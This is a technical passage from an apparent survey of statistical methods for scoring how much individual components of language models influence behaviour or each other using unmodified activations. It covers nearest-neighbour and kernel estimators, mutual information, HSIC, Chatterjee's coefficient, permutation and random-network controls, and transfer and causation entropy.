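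Saha and colleagues rely on a result that gives another case where recorded data are enough. Conditioning on a group of variables gives the same answer as setting them if there are no hidden common causes and the group contains every possible cause of its members. For an attention head, the group must include the prompt, and once the prompt is fixed, no natural variation remains to measure.

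## Estimating the score without assuming a functional form

In practice, the joint distribution of a component's activation $A_c$ and the behaviour measure $Y$ is unknown, so a researcher must use pairs recorded on a finite set of prompts to estimate how well $A_c$ predicts $Y$. Linear regression is the obvious tool, but it can miss a nonlinear relation entirely.

Suppose a head's activation $A$ takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, each on a fifth of the prompts, and the behaviour measure is $Y = A^2$. Then $Y$ is 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 2.8. Since $A$ averages zero, its covariance with $Y$ is the average of $A^3$, which is zero. The best-fitting line is therefore flat at 2, with an $R^2$ of 0. But $A$ determines $Y$ exactly, so the marginal influence is 1. A head would show this pattern if later layers responded to the size of its output but not its sign.

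*Statistical dependence* (2018) describes an old remedy called maximal correlation, which is the largest correlation obtainable by applying any function to each variable. It is zero only if the variables are independent, but it is difficult to compute in general. In the example, squaring $A$ gives a correlation of 1. A nonparametric estimator can find this relation without the researcher having to guess the transformation, but it still needs an assumption, usually that prompts with similar activations have similar behaviour.

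### From prompts to a held-out score

The whole procedure has eight steps:

1. Draw prompts independently from a stated distribution, say 2,000 sentences of the indirect object task.
2. Run the unmodified network once on each prompt. Save every component's activation at one fixed position, together with the behaviour measure.
3. Set aside some of the prompts, perhaps a fifth, as a held-out set.
4. Reduce each activation to a few numbers, using only the training prompts to choose the reduction.
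5. Fit a predictor of $Y$ on the training prompts.
6. Measure its error on the held-out prompts.
7. Repeat the analysis with the link between activation and behaviour broken, to see what scores arise by chance.
8. Correct for the number of components tested, and give an interval for each score.

The final token is usually the safest position for recording activations. If prompts differ in length, the tenth token may be a name in one and a verb in another, so activations there are hard to compare across prompts.

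When prompts come from templates, two sentences that share a template and both names are nearly identical. If one is in the training set and the other is in the held-out set, a predictor can do well on the second by memorizing the first. Keeping such sentences on the same side of the split avoids this.

For a head in GPT-2 small, step 4 can reduce the vector that the head adds to the residual stream from 768 coordinates to 64 without losing information, because the head computes that vector from only 64 numbers by a linear map. Reducing it further discards information. Principal component analysis, the usual choice, keeps the directions in which the activation varies most, which are not necessarily the ones related to $Y$. A reduction that uses $Y$ can keep better directions, but if the researcher computes it on all the prompts, information about the held-out answers leaks into the predictor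 and the score comes out too high.

The held-out score is

$$\hat M_c = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (Y_i - \hat f(A_{c,i}))^2}{\sum_i (Y_i - \bar Y)^2}$$

where the sums run over held-out prompts, $\hat f$ is the fitted predictor and $\bar Y$ is the average of $Y$ on the training prompts. It can be negative, which means that the predictor did worse than the plain average.

### Nearest-neighbour and kernel regression

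Nearest-neighbour regression predicts $Y$ for a new prompt by finding the $k$ training prompts with the closest activations and averaging their behaviour:

$$\hat f(a) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \in N_k(a)} Y_i$$

Here $N_k(a)$ is the set of those $k$ prompts. Kernel regression uses all the training prompts but gives nearer ones more weight:

$$\hat f(a) = \frac{\sum_i K\big((a - A_i)/h\big)\, Y_i}{\sum_i K\big((a - A_i)/h\big)}$$

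The kernel $K$ is typically a Gaussian bump, and the bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

Both methods assume that $Y$ changes little over the distances they average across. In the example with $Y = A^2$, a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.3 gives an $R^2$ of almost 1. With a bandwidth of 1, the prediction at $A = 0$ is 0.92 instead of 0, and the $R^2$ falls to 0.63. A very wide kernel predicts the overall average everywhere, so it misses the relation entirely, as the straight line does. Researchers normally choose $h$ or $k$ by cross-validation within the training set.

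A small $k$ causes a different error. Averaging over $k$ neighbours leaves some of their scatter in the prediction, so even with unlimited data the expected error is $(1 + 1/k)$ times the unexplained variance. If the true marginal influence is 0.5, the held-out score tends to 0.45 with ten neighbours and to 0 with one. But a single neighbour is enough if the researcher computes a covariance instead of a squared error. A prompt and its nearest neighbour are like two independent draws at the same activation, so

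$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y_i,\, Y_{\text{neighbour of } i})}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} \to M_c$$

as the number of prompts grows.

Distances also depend on units. If one coordinate of the activation varies a hundred times as much as the others, it determines which prompts count as neighbours, even if it is unrelated to the behaviour. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance prevents this, but irrelevant coordinates then affect distances as much as relevant ones.

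### The cost of dimension

With more coordinates, each prompt's neighbours are further away. For kernel regression in $d$ dimensions, when the true function has two derivatives, the squared error has two parts. Averaging over a region of width $h$ gives a squared bias of order $h^4$. The region contains about $n h^d$ prompts, so the variance of the average is of order $1/(n h^d)$. The total is smallest when the two parts are of equal order, and it then falls with the number of prompts $n$ as

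$$n^{-4/(4+d)}$$

Halving the error therefore takes $2^{(4+d)/4}$ times as many prompts.

| Dimensions kept | Factor by which the number of prompts must grow |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 11 |
| 64 | 131,072 |
| 768 | about $10^{58}$ |

For a full 64-dimensional head output, a researcher with 1,000 prompts would need 131 million to halve the error. This figure is a worst-case guarantee for smooth functions, and real activations may require fewer prompts. Prompts from a few templates differ in only a few ways, so their activations may lie near a surface of far fewer than 64 dimensions, which nearest-neighbour methods can benefit from. A researcher can check by computing the score with a quarter, a half and all of the prompts. If the score is still rising, the estimate depends on the sample size.

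Dimension also affects comparisons between components. An MLP's output can vary in all 768 directions, so at the same number of prompts it may score lower than a head simply because its neighbours are further apart. Reducing every component to the same number of coordinates makes the comparison fairer, although those coordinates may capture most of one component's variation and little of another's.

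### Mutual information from nearest neighbours

A direct way to estimate mutual information is to sort both variables into bins and count, but the number of bins grows exponentially with dimension. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, use distances between points instead. For each prompt, they find the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the joint space, where the distance between two prompts is the larger of their distance in activation and their distance in behaviour. They then count the prompts that are closer than this in activation alone, $n_A$, and in behaviour alone, $n_Y$. The estimate is

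$$\hat I = \psi(k) + \psi(n) - \big\langle \psi(n_A + 1) + \psi(n_Y + 1) \big\rangle$$

The brackets mean an average over prompts, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If activation and behaviour are strongly related, prompts that are close in one are also close in the other, so the counts are small and the estimate is large.

The method uses the same distance for all the counts so that the errors partly cancel. The derivation assumes that the probability density is constant within each neighbourhood. Kraskov and colleagues found in simulations that the estimate averaged zero for independent variables, whatever their distributions and dimensions. They conjecture that this is exact but have no proof. This is useful here because a component unrelated to the behaviour should score near zero without any correction.

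The method works much less well for strong relations. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, prove that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the true mutual information. For two variables, they show that the estimate from a variant of this formula cannot exceed

$$\log(n - 1) + \frac{k-1}{k}$$

With 1,000 prompts and $k = 3$, the ceiling is about 7.6 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. Reaching a true value of 10 nats takes at least 11,000 prompts, and reaching 20 nats takes about 250 million. The ceiling comes from assuming that density is constant within a box around a few points. When the relation is nearly deterministic, the points lie along a thin curve, so most of the box is empty.

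This failure matters for neural networks because the true mutual information is infinite for any activation that identifies the prompt. The estimate then depends on the number of prompts and on how closely similar activations go with similar behaviour. Gao and colleagues propose a correction that fits a small rotated box to each set of neighbours, which replaces the assumption of constant density with the weaker assumption that the relation is locally a straight line. In their tests on 5,000 simulated points, the standard estimate levelled off as the noise shrank, while the corrected one kept rising. The correction is an improvement for ranking components by strength of relation, but it cannot provide a meaningful finite value when the true mutual information is infinite.

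Repeated values, such as the many zeros of a sparse autoencoder feature, are also a problem because the activation has no density at those values. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) develops a nearest-neighbour estimator for such data, including a conditional version.

### The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, compares similarities between pairs of prompts. The researcher builds one table $K$ of similarities in activation and another table $L$ of similarities in behaviour, usually with a Gaussian kernel:

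$$K_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|A_i - A_j\|^2}{2h_A^2}\right), \qquad L_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{(Y_i - Y_j)^2}{2h_Y^2}\right)$$

The estimate is then

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\, \mathrm{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

Multiplying by $H$ subtracts row and column averages, so the formula is in effect a covariance between the two tables. It is large when pairs of prompts with similar activations also tend to have similar behaviour. With a Gaussian kernel, its population value is zero only if $A_c$ and $Y$ are independent.

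HSIC accepts vectors of any length and needs no fitted predictor, but its values are hard to interpret as influence scores. They have no fixed maximum, are not proportions, and change with both bandwidths, so 0.02 for one head and 0.01 for another does not mean that the first predicts twice as well. Dividing HSIC by the geometric mean of the HSIC of $A_c$ with itself and that of $Y$ with itself gives centred kernel alignment, a number between 0 and 1 that researchers already use to compare whole layers. In many dimensions, however, all pairs of prompts tend to be about equally far apart, so the table $K$ contains little information. The tables also grow with the square of the sample size, so 10,000 prompts produce 100 million entries in each.

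### Chatterjee's rank correlation

Chatterjee (2019), in *A new coefficient of correlation*, proposes a score that is very simple to compute. Sort the prompts by activation, replace each $Y$ by its rank $r$ among all the values of $Y$, and add up the jumps between neighbours in the sorted list:

$$\xi_n = 1 - \frac{3 \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} |r_{i+1} - r_i|}{n^2 - 1}$$

If $Y$ is unrelated to the activation, the ranks come in random order. The average jump is then $(n+1)/3$, and the expected score is exactly 0. If $Y$ rises steadily with the activation, every jump is 1 and the score is close to 1. With $Y = A^2$ and continuous activations spread symmetrically around zero, the ranks run down from the top to the bottom and back up again. The jumps add up to about $2n$, so the score is about $1 - 6/n$, or 0.994 for 1,000 prompts. (This version of the formula assumes that no two prompts have the same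 $Y$.)

As the sample grows, $\xi_n$ approaches a limit that is 0 only if the variables are independent and 1 only if $Y$ is a function of the activation. Chatterjee's *A survey of some recent developments in measures of association* (2022) explains that if the variables are independent and $Y$ is continuous, the score is approximately normal with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/(5n)}$. This is 0.02 for 1,000 prompts, and we can use it to compute a p-value without shuffling the data. *Efficient estimation of measures of functional dependence* (2026) derives the theory for estimating two broader classes of such measures as precisely as possible.

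The coefficient is poor at detecting weak relations. According to *On boosting the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation* (2021), the smallest correlation a test based on it can detect with $n$ prompts shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for standard parametric tests. Detecting a correlation half as strong therefore takes 16 times as many prompts, rather than 4 times as many. This matters little for finding the strongest heads, but the test can easily miss a weak one.

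Sorting also requires the activation to be a single number. Azadkia and Chatterjee (2019), in *A simple measure of conditional dependence*, extend the idea to vectors and to conditional scores by using nearest neighbours in place of sorted order. As *On Azadkia-Chatterjee's conditional dependence coefficient* (2021) explains, both coefficients amount to regression with a single nearest neighbour. Let $R_i$ be the rank of $Y_i$, let $N(i)$ be the prompt closest to $i$ in the activations $A_S$ of the other components, and let $M(i)$ be the prompt closest to $i$ in $A_S$ and $A_c$ together. Then

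$$T_n = \frac{\sum_i \left(\min\{R_i, R_{M(i)}\} - \min\{R_i, R_{N(i)}\}\right)}{\sum_i \left(R_i - \min\{R_i, R_{N(i)}\}\right)}$$

The minimum of two ranks counts the thresholds that both values of $Y$ reach. If adding $A_c$ gives prompt $i$ a neighbour with more similar behaviour, their values of $Y$ tend to reach more of the same thresholds and the numerator grows.

Azadkia and Chatterjee show that the limit $T$ is a weighted average, over thresholds $t$, of the partial $R^2$ for predicting whether $Y \ge t$. The other predictors leave some variance unexplained, and the partial $R^2$ is the fraction of it that the new predictor explains. Conditional influence has the same numerator but divides by the total variance, so the two scores can differ greatly. For the two heads with a correlation of 0.8 and $Y = A + B$, each head has a conditional influence of 0.1. But once either head is known,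 the other explains all the remaining variance, so $T = 1$ for both, and a researcher who used $T_n$ would conclude that neither head is redundant.

The coefficient has no tuning parameters, and the only condition for its convergence is that $Y$ is not already a function of $A_S$. If it is, the limit is zero divided by zero. This is rare in ordinary statistics, but it happens in a deterministic network whenever the activations in $S$ identify the prompt. A finite sample will still give an estimate, but that estimate has no defined limit as the sample grows.

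Convergence can also be slow. If the distribution of $Y$ changes smoothly with the activations, and extreme activations are rare enough, the error shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/(p+q)}$, where $p$ and $q$ are the dimensions of $A_S$ and $A_c$. If both have ten dimensions, halving the error would take about a million times as many prompts.

Azadkia and Chatterjee also build a selection procedure from the coefficient. It picks the variable with the highest marginal score, then repeatedly adds the one that most improves on those already chosen, and stops when the best remaining score is zero or negative. For network components, this would give a short list that predicts the behaviour well. If two heads were exact copies, the list would include only one of them, so it is not necessarily the set of heads the network uses.

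### An interval for the score

*A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) defines a variable's importance as the loss in predictive performance when the best possible predictor cannot use that variable. "Algorithm-agnostic" means that the definition refers to the best predictor for the data, whichever learning method the analyst uses to approximate it. If performance is measured by $R^2$ and the variables are components, the importance $\psi_c$ of component $c$ is its conditional influence given all the others. The best predictor is denoted $f$ when it can use component $c$ and $f_{-c}$ when it cannot.

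The researcher can estimate the score by cross-fitting. This means dividing the prompts into, say, five parts, fitting both predictors on four of them and recording both errors on the fifth. After each part has served once as the test set, the researcher averages the five results. Every prompt contributes to the test error, but no predictor is tested on a prompt it was fitted to. The split lets the researcher use flexible methods such as random forests or neural networks, which can otherwise overfit too much for the theory to hold.

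For an approximate 95% interval, compute for each prompt

$$\phi_i = \frac{(Y_i - \hat f_{-c})^2 - (Y_i - \hat f)^2 - \hat\psi_c\,(Y_i - \bar Y)^2}{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(Y)}$$

and take $\hat\psi_c \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{sd}(\phi)/\sqrt{n}$. The interval ignores the error in the fitted predictors themselves. That is acceptable because the error enters the score only as a square: a predictor that is off by a tenth of a standard deviation lowers the $R^2$ by just 0.01. Williamson and colleagues therefore require only that the predictors approach the best ones faster than $n^{-1/4}$.

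That condition is hard to meet in high dimensions. For a function with two derivatives, the root mean squared error typically falls as $n^{-2/(4+d)}$, which is faster than $n^{-1/4}$ only if $d$ is less than 4. With more dimensions, a valid interval requires further assumptions, such as that the function is smoother or depends on only a few of the coordinates. A predictor that takes in all 144 heads of GPT-2 small has at least 144 dimensions, so a conditional score with a valid interval is realistic only for a small named set of heads, unless the researcher makes strong assumptions about the function.

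The interval also fails when the true importance is zero. The two predictors then converge to the same function, $\phi_i$ shrinks to zero for every prompt, and the calculated width no longer matches the actual error. Williamson and colleagues avoid this by estimating the two performances on separate halves of the data, so that their errors are independent. This fix requires the full set of inputs to have some predictive value, so it works for a useless head among useful ones. Marginal scores near zero need a different test, because the full set is then a single head with little or no predictive value.

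In a large sample, almost any component's importance will differ detectably from zero. The same method can instead test whether the importance exceeds a threshold that the researcher chooses, such as 1% of the variance. This test is probably more sensible for a network, because every component receives information from the same prompt.

Bootstrapping is a popular alternative for computing intervals. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistics in interpretability, recommends it partly because it can reuse saved activations. But the usual bootstrap draws prompts with replacement, so about 63% of the draws have an exact copy elsewhere in the sample. A nearest-neighbour method then matches those draws to their copies, which have the same $Y$, and this inflates the score. Resampling only the held-out errors, without refitting the predictor, avoids the problem.

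### Shuffled prompts and many components

A permutation test covers the marginal scores. The researcher shuffles the values of $Y$ among the prompts, which destroys any relation with the activations, and repeats the analysis from the choice of dimensions onwards. After $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : \hat M_c^{(b)} \ge \hat M_c\}}{B + 1}$$

The added 1 keeps the false positive rate at or below its nominal level for any $B$. With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Shuffling takes little compute for nearest-neighbour methods if the reduction does not use $Y$, because the activations stay the same and the neighbours need to be found only once.

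The test assumes that the prompts are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the $Y$ values would be equally likely if there were no relation. Prompts that share a template or a pair of names can violate this assumption, in which case each group may have to be moved as a unit when shuffling.

Testing many components produces chance findings. If none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had any relation to the behaviour, an average of 7.2 would still pass a 5% test. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00035 here and requires at least 2,879 shuffles. An option that needs fewer shuffles is to apply each shuffle to all the heads at once and record only the highest score among them. A head then counts as significant if its real score exceeds 95% of these maxima. This method also accounts for correlation between heads, whereas Bonferroni loses some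 power by not doing so. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits only the expected share of false positives among the heads that pass.

Shuffling cannot provide a null for conditional influence, because it also destroys the relation between $A_c$ and the other components. A valid null would keep that relation and break only the link between $A_c$ and $Y$ that remains once $A_S$ is known. Azadkia and Chatterjee point out that this problem has no general solution for continuous variables. No test can keep its false-positive rate below a fixed level for every distribution without conditional dependence and still reliably detect even one chosen alternative, so some assumption about the distribution is necessary.

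### Findings in random networks

Passing a permutation test shows that a component's activation is related to the behaviour, but not that the relation comes from anything the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions using the standard analysis of the time. The paper runs an equivalent experiment on BERT, an older language model, with all its weights randomised. It correlates the principal components of the model's activations on 300 film reviews with whether each review was positive. Many of the correlations were significant at the 5% level, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted the sentiment better than chance.

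A correction for multiple tests should remove the individual correlations, as the paper acknowledges. The classifier's success is real and therefore harder to dismiss, because random layers scramble the words of a review but do not erase them. So the paper proposes a different baseline, which comes from running the same analysis on $B$ copies of the network with random weights and using their scores in the formula for $\hat p$ in place of the shuffled ones.

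The paper tested this on three tasks with 100 random copies. For sentiment, with 1,000 reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than random guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. For this task, the random copies kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, and passing them through the random layers lowered it to about 0.38. The trained layers did better than the random ones, by about 25 standard deviations in the last layers.

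This control is harder to apply to predictive influence. The target in the three tasks was a fixed label, but the behaviour measure is the network's own output, so randomising the weights changes it too. The components of a random network still add their vectors to the residual stream, so its output still depends on them. If they predict that output, the prediction reflects a real computation and not a false finding.

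The closer analogue keeps $Y$ from the trained network and takes only the activations from the random copies. A random head had no part in producing this $Y$. Whatever it predicts must come from information about the prompt that survives random weights, and the quantity of interest is the excess over that:

$$\Delta_c = \hat M_c^{\text{trained}} - \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \hat M_c^{(b)}$$

On the indirect object task, for example, the built-in bias towards "John" makes the logit difference depend partly on which name is the answer. The answer is the name that appears once. A random head spreads its attention fairly evenly, so it gives the repeated name about twice the weight of the answer, and its output could therefore predict part of the logit difference. The head would pass a permutation test because the relation is real, but this control would subtract its contribution.

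A narrower version randomises only the weights of head $c$ and computes the head's output from the saved residual stream. This output does not go back into the network, so the forward pass that produced $Y$ is unchanged. Comparing the randomised head with the trained one separates what the learned weights contribute from what the stream already contained.

The control is useless if the predictor is unlimited, because saturation affects random networks too. Both networks would score 1, and the excess would be zero. The limits on the predictor, the prompts and the dimensions must also be identical for both networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a random rotation of the activations among the baselines that need less compute, but this baseline doesn't work for methods that use ordinary distances. Rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so nearest neighbours, Gaussian kernels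 and HSIC return exactly the same score.

### Published tests on network components

As of October 2026, no published paper appears to score a network's components by nonparametrically predicting the network's behaviour from unmodified activations. The estimators come from statistics, where researchers used them on simulated data and ordinary datasets. Williamson and colleagues, for instance, applied theirs to HIV-1's resistance to an antibody. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* describes another method, which estimates directly from data how fast the outcome changes with one variable while the others stay fixed. It was tested on three tabular datasets. Researchers have tried the random-network control with classifiers and linear regression on whole layers, but the version with $\Delta_c$ follows from the argument above and has not itself been tested.

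A few recent papers use similar methods. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) ranks attention heads by how well a linear classifier predicts a label from each head's output on held-out data. This score uses natural activations, but the classifier is linear and predicts a label rather than the network's behaviour. In a Llama model, the classifier for the best head reached an accuracy of 0.785, yet steering the selected heads did not shift the answers in the intended direction.

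*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) ranks heads by an "endogenous" correlation, measured without perturbing the network, and by an interventional one. The heads that appear most often in the top ten under each ranking overlap heavily. Both scores are correlations, so neither would detect a head like the one with $Y = A^2$.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) scores the components of Pythia-6.9B by splitting the network's computation into linear terms, and checks the scores against 156 knockouts. Within layers, the rank correlation between the scores and the damage from the knockouts was 0.86 for effects through attention heads and 0.90 for effects through MLPs. But these scores use the network's weights as well as its activations, and they don't involve predicting $Y$. The correlations are evidence that scores from unmodified runs can predict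 the effects of knockouts, but not evidence that a nonparametric predictor would do equally well.

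## Influence of one component on another

The target of the prediction doesn't have to be the network's output. It can also be the activation of a later component $d$, in which case the score describes the connection from $c$ to $d$:

$$C_{c \to d \mid S} = \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(A_d \mid A_S)] - E[\mathrm{Var}(A_d \mid A_S, A_c)]}{\mathrm{Var}(A_d)}$$

This is conditional influence with $A_d$ in place of $Y$. If $A_d$ is a vector, each variance is a sum over its coordinates.

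The recordings are the same as before, but this step requires many more scores. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, so about 475 pairs would pass a 5% test by chance. Each pair already has an edge in the network's graph from the earlier head to the later one, and the score is meant to estimate how much that edge carries on the chosen prompts. An edge with a high score may still be unimportant for a task, since $d$ may have no effect on the behaviour measure.

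Components can also predict each other when neither can influence the other. For example, heads in the same layer run in parallel, but they overlap too in the OLMo-2 measurements.

### Granger causality and transfer entropy

Researchers who study economies, brains and climates have long had to infer connections from recordings alone. Many of their methods go back to the economist Clive Granger. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (Sun, Taylor and Bollt, 2014) summarises his definition of a cause in two principles: the cause comes before the effect, and it contains information about the effect that is not available otherwise.

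Take two time series, $x$ and $y$. Granger's test predicts the next value of $x$ by linear regression, first from the past of $x$ alone and then from the past of both. With one step of history, the measure is

$$F_{y \to x} = \ln \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x_{t+1} \mid x_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, y_t)}$$

where the variances are those of the regression errors. Transfer entropy replaces the regression with conditional mutual information, so it can detect relations of any form:

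$$T_{y \to x} = I(x_{t+1};\, y_t \mid x_t) = h(x_{t+1} \mid x_t) - h(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, y_t)$$

Here $h$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Schreiber proposed transfer entropy in *Measuring Information Transfer* because ordinary mutual information is symmetric and so doesn't indicate direction.

For Gaussian variables, Granger's measure is twice the transfer entropy, as Barnett, Barrett and Seth proved in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (2009). If adding $y$ halves the error variance, Granger's measure is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, and the transfer entropy is 0.35 nats, or 0.5 bits. Both depend only on the ratio of the error variances with and without $y$, so they can be large when conditional influence is small. If the past of $x$ already explains 90% of the variance and $y$ halves the rest, the conditional influence is only 0.05.

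### Layer order in place of time

In a forward pass, a head in layer 4 can affect a head in layer 9 but not the reverse, so layer order satisfies Granger's first principle. Layer order also helps in choosing $S$, which should contain only components before $d$. A component after $d$ may combine the outputs of $c$ and $d$, and conditioning on it can make $c$ and $d$ predict each other even if they are independent.

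Layer order can't satisfy the second principle, since an early component may predict a later one only because both depend on the same prompt. Researchers in cell biology apply transfer entropy to molecular signals, and *Information-theoretic analysis of the directional influence between cellular processes* (2017) describes it as a measure of predictability, not causality.

Transfer entropy also requires the target's own past, which a component doesn't have within one forward pass. The nearest substitute is the residual stream just before the component. But an MLP's output is an exact function of the stream at its position, so conditioning on that stream leaves no variance for earlier components to explain, and they all score zero.

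An alternative is to treat successive tokens as time steps. Each component then has a past, but false links can run backwards through the layers. At each token, the last layer of a language model holds a prediction of the next token, and the first layer's activations at the next token depend heavily on what that token is. On ordinary text, the last layer at one token would therefore help to predict the first layer at the next, and the transfer entropy would be positive. Yet the network has no path between them while it reads a fixed text. (When it generates the text itself, there is a path through the chosen token.)

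### A causality matrix for OPT-125m

An early attempt to map influence between the layers of a language model avoids these problems by adding noise. *Causal Graph in Language Model Rediscovers Cortical Hierarchy in Human Narrative Processing* (He and Toyoizumi, 2023) studies OPT-125m, a 12-layer model with 768 numbers in its residual stream, to find out whether features that draw on more sources in earlier layers better predict activity in higher regions of the brain.

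They added random noise $dX$ to the activations of layer 4, let the rest of the network run, and recorded the change $dY$ in layer 9. They projected both onto the 20 principal components of their layers and computed

$$C_\tau = \frac{d\bar Y^\top d\bar X_\tau}{T - \tau}$$

where $T$ is the number of time steps and $\tau$ is the lag between perturbation and response. Each entry is the covariance between the noise in one layer-4 dimension and the response in one layer-9 dimension. He and Toyoizumi summed the absolute values over lags and counted every entry above the median as a causal link. The number of links into a layer-9 dimension is its in-degree, which they used to divide the 20 dimensions into a low half and a high half.

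They checked the result against brain scans of 345 people listening to stories. For each half, they fitted a linear model that predicted brain activity from those dimensions, then compared the two models' accuracy in each region. The half with more links had its greatest advantage in regions whose activity changes slowly, which many neuroscientists place higher in the brain's hierarchy. Across 44 regions, the rank correlation between this advantage and the region's time constant was 0.54. The correlation was 0.47 for GPT-2, but only 0.23 for the larger OPT-350m, which was not significant.

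The word "causal" is justified in one respect. The researchers chose the noise independently of the text, so a response to the noise can't come from a shared dependence on the text. Using this noise also makes the matrix the result of an intervention, not a natural-variation score. A natural version would use the ordinary variation of both layers, which could vary together only because both depend on the text.

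The links themselves are weaker evidence. With a threshold at the median, about half of the 400 entries count as links in any network, even an untrained one. A covariance also misses responses that depend on the size of a perturbation but not its sign. He and Toyoizumi did not ablate any of the layer-4 dimensions to test whether the links predicted the damage, and agreement with brain scans is only indirect evidence about the network. The noise also passes through layers 5 to 8 before reaching layer 9, so an entry doesn't distinguish a direct effect of layer 4 on layer 9 from one relayed by the layers between them.

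### Causation entropy and the missing middle node

Sun and colleagues address the problem of relayed effects with causation entropy, which generalises transfer entropy by conditioning on any chosen set of nodes. For a single forward pass, where the time indices drop out, it is

$$C_{c \to d \mid S} = h(A_d \mid A_S) - h(A_d \mid A_S, A_c)$$

In their time-series version, the measure reduces to transfer entropy if $S$ contains only the target.

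A chain of three components shows why the choice of $S$ matters. Let $B = A + e_1$ and $C = B + e_2$, where $A$, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ represent the contributions of other components. $C$ has variance 3, so $A$ alone explains a third of it, but $A$ adds nothing once $B$ is known. A researcher who scored pairs in isolation would draw a direct connection from $A$ to $C$ that doesn't exist.

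The table compares this chain with two networks in which $A$ does have a direct connection to $C$.

| Network | Score of $A$ for $C$, nothing else known (bits) | Score of $A$ for $C$, $B$ known (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| $C = B + e_2$ | 0.29 | 0 |
| $C = A + B + e_2$ | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| $C = A + B + e_2$, with $e_1$ reduced to variance 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.06 |

In the last row, $B$ is almost a copy of $A$, so the score of a real connection falls close to zero, as it did for the two correlated heads. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) derives a general reduction of this kind for both measures.

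The link from $A$ to $C$ in the first row is real but indirect, since ablating $A$ would change $B$ and therefore $C$. Someone looking for a circuit's direct connections should condition on $B$, but someone who wants to know whether $A$ affects $C$ at all should not.

Conditioning on everything else is rarely possible with limited data, so Sun and colleagues build the conditioning set step by step. Their algorithm selects nodes as Azadkia and Chatterjee's procedure does, but scores them by causation entropy. When no remaining node adds information about the target, the algorithm removes each selected node that adds none given the others. They prove that if the entropies are known exactly, it finds all the nodes that directly influence the target, and no others.

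The proof assumes that every direct cause has a detectable effect no matter which other causes are known. In the proof's model, each node has its own random fluctuation, but the nodes of a trained network do not. If the first component chosen identifies the prompt, it determines the target exactly, so the algorithm stops and returns that component as the only cause. Restricting the predictor avoids this, but then the theorem no longer applies.

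### Failures in small logic circuits

Transfer entropy makes countable errors even without noise or missing recordings. In *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019) began with single logic gates whose two inputs are independent fair coin flips.

| Gate | Entropy of the output (bits) | Transfer entropy from each input (bits) | Information missed (bits) |
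|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of one input | 1.00 | 1.00 and 0 | 0 |
| AND | 0.81 | 0.31 and 0.31 | 0.19 |
| XOR | 1.00 | 0 and 0 | 1.00 |

An XOR gate outputs 1 when its inputs differ. Knowing only one input leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, so both inputs score zero even though together they determine the output. If the output feeds back as one of the two inputs, the other input scores the full bit and the feedback scores zero. *Information theoretic analysis of computational models* (2021) explains this by splitting transfer entropy into the information unique to the source and the information that exists only in the combination of the source with the target's own past. For XOR, all the information is of the second kind, so it is credited to whichever input counts as the source.

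A similar case can arise in a transformer. An attention head's output is a value multiplied by an attention weight. Suppose one earlier component sets the weight to 0 or 1, and another independently sets the value to −1 or +1, with equal probabilities. The average output is zero for either weight, so the first component's marginal influence on the head is zero. Once the value is known, the weight explains half of the output's variance.

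Conditional on one input of an XOR gate, the other has a causation entropy of exactly one bit. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami therefore seem to go too far in holding that the problem extends to causation entropy because Shannon's information relates only two variables at a time. The right condition is hard to find, though, because an algorithm that starts by conditioning on no nodes gets zero for each input and stops.

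To learn how often such gates matter, they evolved networks of 16 binary neurons connected by two-input gates. Of 100 populations, 98 produced a network that detected motion perfectly, and 71 of another 100 produced one that located sounds perfectly. They then removed gates one at a time to find the essential ones. From the types of those gates, they calculated that transfer entropy would capture at most 3.31 bits and miss at least 1.33 bits per motion network, and would capture at most 3.95 bits and miss at least 2.39 bits per sound network.

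They then recorded every neuron on every possible trial and computed the transfer entropy between all pairs. The wiring and logic of each network gave an approximate ground truth. Counting any positive value as a link, they found these averages per network:

| Task | Correct links | False links | Share of real links found |
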